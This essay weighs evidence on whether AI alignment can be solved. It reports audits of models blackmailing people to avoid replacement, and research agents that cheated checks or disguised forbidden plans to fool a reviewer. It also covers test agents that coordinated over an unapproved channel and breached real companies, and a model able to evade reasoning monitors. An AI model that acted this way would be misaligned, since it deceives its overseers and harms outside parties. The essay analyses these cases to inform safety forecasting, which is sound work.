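People often cite two episodes as evidence that alignment is intractable. The first concerns MIRI, which began its main research push in 2017. In December 2020, Nate Soares wrote that the push had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. In January 2024, MIRI announced that it thought the alignment field was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, and that policy and communications would probably take priority over its own research.

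Someone who treats solvability as binary should count this as one small failed programme. In an update that December, MIRI (2024) reported spending between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year on all its work from 2019 to 2023. A commenter on the January announcement guessed that only 10 to 20 people anywhere had developed original approaches to the core problem, and that many of them shared the same background assumptions. The announcement is a judgement about the same record, so it shouldn't count as a second failure.

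MIRI's claim was about speed. According to a footnote to the January statement, Soares and Yudkowsky think people should first enhance their own intelligence, for example by uploading minds to computers, and then leave alignment to the smarter people. This plan implies a low ceiling for people as they are now. It also implies no probability on "never", because it makes sense only if a solution exists.

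OpenAI's Superalignment team looks like a better test because it started with a nearly complete standard, missing only an acceptable probability of failure. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) named the systems (AI much smarter than people), the deadline (July 2027) and the budget (the promised fifth of OpenAI's computing power). It also defined success, which included convincing the machine learning and safety community with evidence and arguments.

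OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after ten months. Both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had just left. Half a dozen people who knew the team's work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it never received anything close to the promised computing power and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for more. OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply with its other research teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024).

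The team numbered about 25 people at the end. If it was that size throughout, it did about 20 person-years of work, or 0.2% of the middle estimate for the whole field. The four-year programme with a fifth of OpenAI's computing power never took place, so it can't be counted as a failed attempt. The episode is much better evidence about the cost blank in the standard, because it shows a leading company declining to commit resources it had publicly promised.

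The research itself continued. The team's best-known paper, from December 2023, described using a weak model to control a stronger one. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, have since built AI agents that propose and test ideas for training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, they report that the agents outperform human researchers.

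### Misbehaviour that people can find

Leike's main evidence in *Alignment is not solved* comes from automated audits. An auditing model receives a scenario, such as a shutdown that the tested model could prevent only by harming people, and tries to get the tested model to misbehave. A third model grades the transcript. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, was much more aligned than Anthropic's models from four months earlier, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November, did better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5.

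The most striking result is for agentic misalignment, in which a model acting on its own turns against the people it works for, for example by blackmailing them to avoid replacement. Leike reports that it fell to "essentially 0" with Sonnet 4.5 and was still at that level in January 2026. The fix took only some example data, some training prompts and some synthetic data for the model that assigns rewards. Early in 2025, models trained heavily on rewards had been lying, cheating on tests and resorting to blackmail, and Leike had been nervous enough to write an internal memo about it, which he now says didn't age well.

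None of this changes a binary reader's estimate, but a graded reader can compare it with the signs that *How difficult is AI Alignment?* lists for each level of difficulty. At levels 1 to 3, misbehaviour is visible and quick patches usually work if developers apply them consistently, which describes 2025 fairly well. At level 4, a system misbehaves only when people couldn't catch it, so it would also get excellent audit scores. The audits therefore count against the view that training with rewards was about to produce open, unfixable misbehaviour, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the problem is easy or moderately hard.

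These results would not be evidence of alignment if the models behaved well only because they recognised the tests. Leike offers good evidence that this wasn't so in at least one case. Anthropic found a dataset that was making Opus 4.5 much more aware of being tested, and removed it. The model became less aware and also less misaligned. If awareness had been hiding a lot of bad behaviour, reducing it should have exposed that behaviour.

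He adds that training can push just as easily in the other direction, and that it would be pretty easy to make an equally capable but evil version of Claude. So the audits show that developers can steer present models easily, but not whether every developer will steer them well.

The same essay also reports bad news, which bears more directly on systems that humans can't check. In 2025 there was a lack of progress on hard tasks that nobody can grade reliably. Leike's best guess is that the hard-to-grade tasks for which his team had trustworthy answers don't benefit from reasoning, so the techniques had nothing to improve. If he is right, this was partly a search with a broken sensor, like the one for the beacons of Flight 447, and the failure should count for less. It is still the closest thing in the record to a direct test of the skill that will matter most.

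### AI agents that fix measured failures

The ten alignment failures that AI agents reduced in the August 2026 study were the opposite kind of task, because each had a score. For each failure, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 read the research literature, propose training methods, try them on a small model and build on one another's results for up to 48 hours. Chen and colleagues scored each method on each test by how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

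> gap closed = (new score − starting score) / (perfect score − starting score)

A model that goes from 40% honest answers to 91% has closed 85% of the gap to 100%. Results from three to five tests for the same failure were combined using the geometric mean, which is low if a method does poorly on even one test. Closing 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three tests gives 43%, where an ordinary average would give 63%.

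According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. They also beat the untrained model on tests the agents had never seen. For deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for proposals from six experienced researchers.

That comparison with the average human proposal overstates the agents' advantage. Their best method for deception did only 20% better than the best human proposal. The researchers had up to eight hours each and no chance to test and revise, whereas the agents made more than 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the highest of so many noisy scores is partly luck, and they don't treat the result as a direct contest.

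One experiment tested a single step in the chain in which each generation of AI would align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The step worked, but the two models were close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of ability. Sonnet 5 also had an automated audit to measure its progress.

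A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most of the flagged agents had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance, but a few tried to disguise a forbidden plan so that the program reviewing it would approve it. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most cases, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal cheating in its written reasoning.

Fixing ten known failures in small models doesn't meet any standard for superintelligence, so a binary reader can't count it as a success. A graded reader should conclude that developers can reduce failures they know how to measure, which was already fairly likely. Chen and colleagues say the results may not carry over to open-ended work that is hard to supervise. They also worry about failures that appear only after an agent has worked for days. Experiments on those failures would be slow, so alignment could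 fall behind capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

The study also affects how to measure effort in person-years. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a human researcher, so if agent-hours count as effort, the next tenfold increase could arrive long before 2036. But they should count only towards problems that have a score. If a reader using the binary model credited millions of agent-hours to the whole of alignment and the hard part remained unsolved, they would raise the probability of "never" because of work that nobody had aimed at the hard part.

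### Agents that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking skill. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test would score them. At the end of July, the Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests that people had set up wrongly, the earliest of them in April.

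The delays are as informative as the breaches. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out. Anthropic's disclosure came more than three months after the first of its misconfigured tests. People can, in principle, read and understand the work of all these systems. A forecaster who assumes that human checking fails only when people can no longer follow an AI's reasoning is therefore being optimistic, because in practice it fails whenever people stop looking.

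The audits found near-zero agentic misalignment, but this result did not predict the summer incidents. The audits tested whether models turn on their operators under pressure, while the agents in those incidents were overdoing a task they had been given. The main weakness of any low score is that it covers only the failures somebody thought to measure.

People who treat alignment difficulty as a matter of degree can reasonably disagree about where the summer incidents fall on the scale. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* describes an earlier AI research agent that tried to get around limits on its computing time because its objective was only to complete the research. It places that case at levels 1 to 3, because the agent did not try to exploit gaps in its supervision and people caught it. On that reading, the summer incidents resulted from careless testing and crude objectives, and better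 engineering will fix them. But in those incidents, hundreds of supposedly separate agents coordinated through an unapproved channel, which seems to belong higher on the scale.

The binary reader enters nothing. No method had claimed to meet the standard, so none failed it.

### Harder-to-read reasoning and a withheld model

Most of the reassuring evidence so far depends on reading a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. Anthropic caught its cheating agents this way. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger says misaligned models have been easy to spot partly because they write out their misaligned reasoning.

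OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*, the model card reports a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor Astra's reasoning. OpenAI found that models of this class could evade its monitors when testers told them to, but it saw no sign that they hide reasoning inside innocent-looking text. In OpenAI's overall results, Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

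Unnoticed failures can become more common even as a model's behaviour improves, if monitoring gets worse. Suppose a model misbehaves on 2% of tasks and monitors miss 10% of those cases, so that 0.2% of tasks go wrong unnoticed. If its successor misbehaves on only 1% of tasks but monitors miss 40% of those cases, the unnoticed share doubles to 0.4%. A graded reader who had recorded only the fall from 2% to 1% would have updated in the wrong direction. Worse monitoring also makes a clean record weaker evidence in future.

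Part of the concern is that Astra uses looped Transformers, in which the same layers of the network process the information several times, so more of the work can happen before the model writes anything. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that Astra itself worried them less than the precedent. They fear other companies will take the technique further, until people can't read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning. If such a standard is possible, companies are choosing to give up readability for efficiency, and the loss is stronger evidence about cost and competition than about whether a method exists.

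OpenAI then shelved the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Astra had scored a perfect zero for this same behaviour in OpenAI's earlier test of hard and impossible tasks, so progress from one model to the next isn't guaranteed. But this setback is roughly offset because the testers caught the problem and the company held the model back, as Carlsmith's account of evaluation and restraint requires.

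The decision also shows that released models are a selected sample. If companies hold back models that fail their tests, the released ones will look well aligned even if half of all training runs go wrong. A forecaster estimating how reliably the methods work needs to count the withheld models too.

In the same period, Anthropic changed its description of the risk from "very low" in its card for Claude Opus 5 to "low" in its card for Opus 5.5. The direction is worrying, but the adjectives don't show the size of the change, and a company might choose a more cautious word after a bad summer even if the new model is no riskier.

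### How researchers revised their estimates

David Dalrymple made the largest published change, lowering his probability of extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026, before the summer incidents. According to Transformer, he thinks current models are more aligned than he had anticipated, which makes him optimistic about using AI to supervise AI. His change cuts the odds of extinction by a factor of about twelve. To justify that by evidence alone, he would need observations about twelve times as likely if people survive as if they don't.

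Hubinger's revision is much smaller. Of the three threats he considers, he lowered only his estimate for initial training on text, from 5–10% to 1–5%. He gave no new estimates for a misaligned character (10–15%) or for an agent with its own goals (20–25%).

He lowered his estimate for the threat that was already the smallest, and he says he never thought it was most of the problem. If his estimates for the other two are unchanged and all three threats are independent, the midpoints imply that the chance of at least one proving catastrophic fell from 37% to 34%.

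He leaves the largest figure alone because developers have so far done little training on tasks that involve pursuing goals in the real world over long periods, such as running a company. He would therefore expect to see no power-seeking agents yet, whether or not such training creates them, so he doesn't count their absence as evidence. For the character threat, he thinks the cases so far have been the easy version, because people could verify that the model was misaligned. Hubinger and Dalrymple assessed much the same models within a few months of each other. The difference between a factor of twelve and a change of three points comes mostly from how far each thinks good behaviour in systems people can check extends to systems they can't.

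### One update with both models

Suppose both readers start in January 2024 with the prior from the earlier example. They put 20% on worlds where the lowest achievable risk is 50% or more, 50% on worlds where it is 5%, and 30% on worlds where it is 0.01%.

The binary reader updates only on the fact that nobody has met the standard after 65% more effort. This had a 93% chance of happening even if the problem is solvable, so the probability of "never" rises from just 20% to 21% at the 5% standard, and from 70% to 72% at the 1% standard.

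The graded reader gives each item a likelihood in each of the three kinds of world, in the same order. The numbers below are illustrative. They are close together because every item comes from present systems, while the worlds differ in what is achievable for future ones. MIRI's research, the Superalignment team, the shelved model and Anthropic's change of wording are left out because this reader considers each about equally likely in all three worlds.

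| Evidence | Likelihoods | "Never" at the 5% standard | "Never" at the 1% standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, January 2024 | None | 20% | 70% |
| Audits improve, and agentic misalignment falls to near zero | 60%, 80%, 80% | 16% | 68% |
| Little progress on tasks that are hard to grade | 90%, 80%, 75% | 18% | 70% |
| AI agents reduce ten measured failures | 70%, 75%, 75% | 17% | 70% |
| Agents under test reach real systems | 60%, 50%, 40% | 21% | 75% |
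| Reasoning becomes harder to monitor | 60%, 55%, 50% | 23% | 78% |

The summer incidents change this reader's estimate most at the 1% standard, where they add about five points. The likelihoods assigned to the incidents assume that if near-perfect control were achievable, some of it would probably have reached the leading companies by 2026. At the 5% standard, the audits subtract about four points and the incidents add nearly all of them back. Under the same assumptions as before, the overall probability of disaster rises from 12.5% to 14%.

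If the incidents show only that people set up the tests badly, then the incidents were equally likely in every world, and the reader ends at 19% and 72% instead of 23% and 78%. At the 5% standard, whether the reader has become more or less pessimistic since 2024 therefore depends on how they interpret one summer's incidents. If dangerous systems can recognise audits and behave well in them, the first likelihood in the audit row rises from 60% to 80%, and the reader ends at 28% and 79%.

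The first and third rows also overlap, because both rely partly on audits that language models carry out and grade. A flaw in such audits would weaken both rows. A reader who suspects one has reason to give the third row less weight, though dropping it would barely change the result.

Dalrymple's twelvefold change looks very large beside this table, where the audits cut the odds of the worst worlds by only a quarter. It would take about nine independent results of that strength to match his change, though the comparison is rough because his figure is for extinction. Someone defending a change that large has to argue that the audits' likelihoods should be much more extreme. That means arguing that alignment in systems people can check would have been surprising if alignment were going to fail in systems they can't.

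The most informative result would have been clear progress on tasks that are hard to grade, which hasn't happened. Its likelihood in the second row is 10% in the worst worlds, 20% in the middle ones and 25% in the best. If Leike's colleagues had achieved it in 2025, that result alone would have cut the reader's starting probability of "never" from 20% to 10% at the 5% standard, and from 70% to 62% at the 1% standard.
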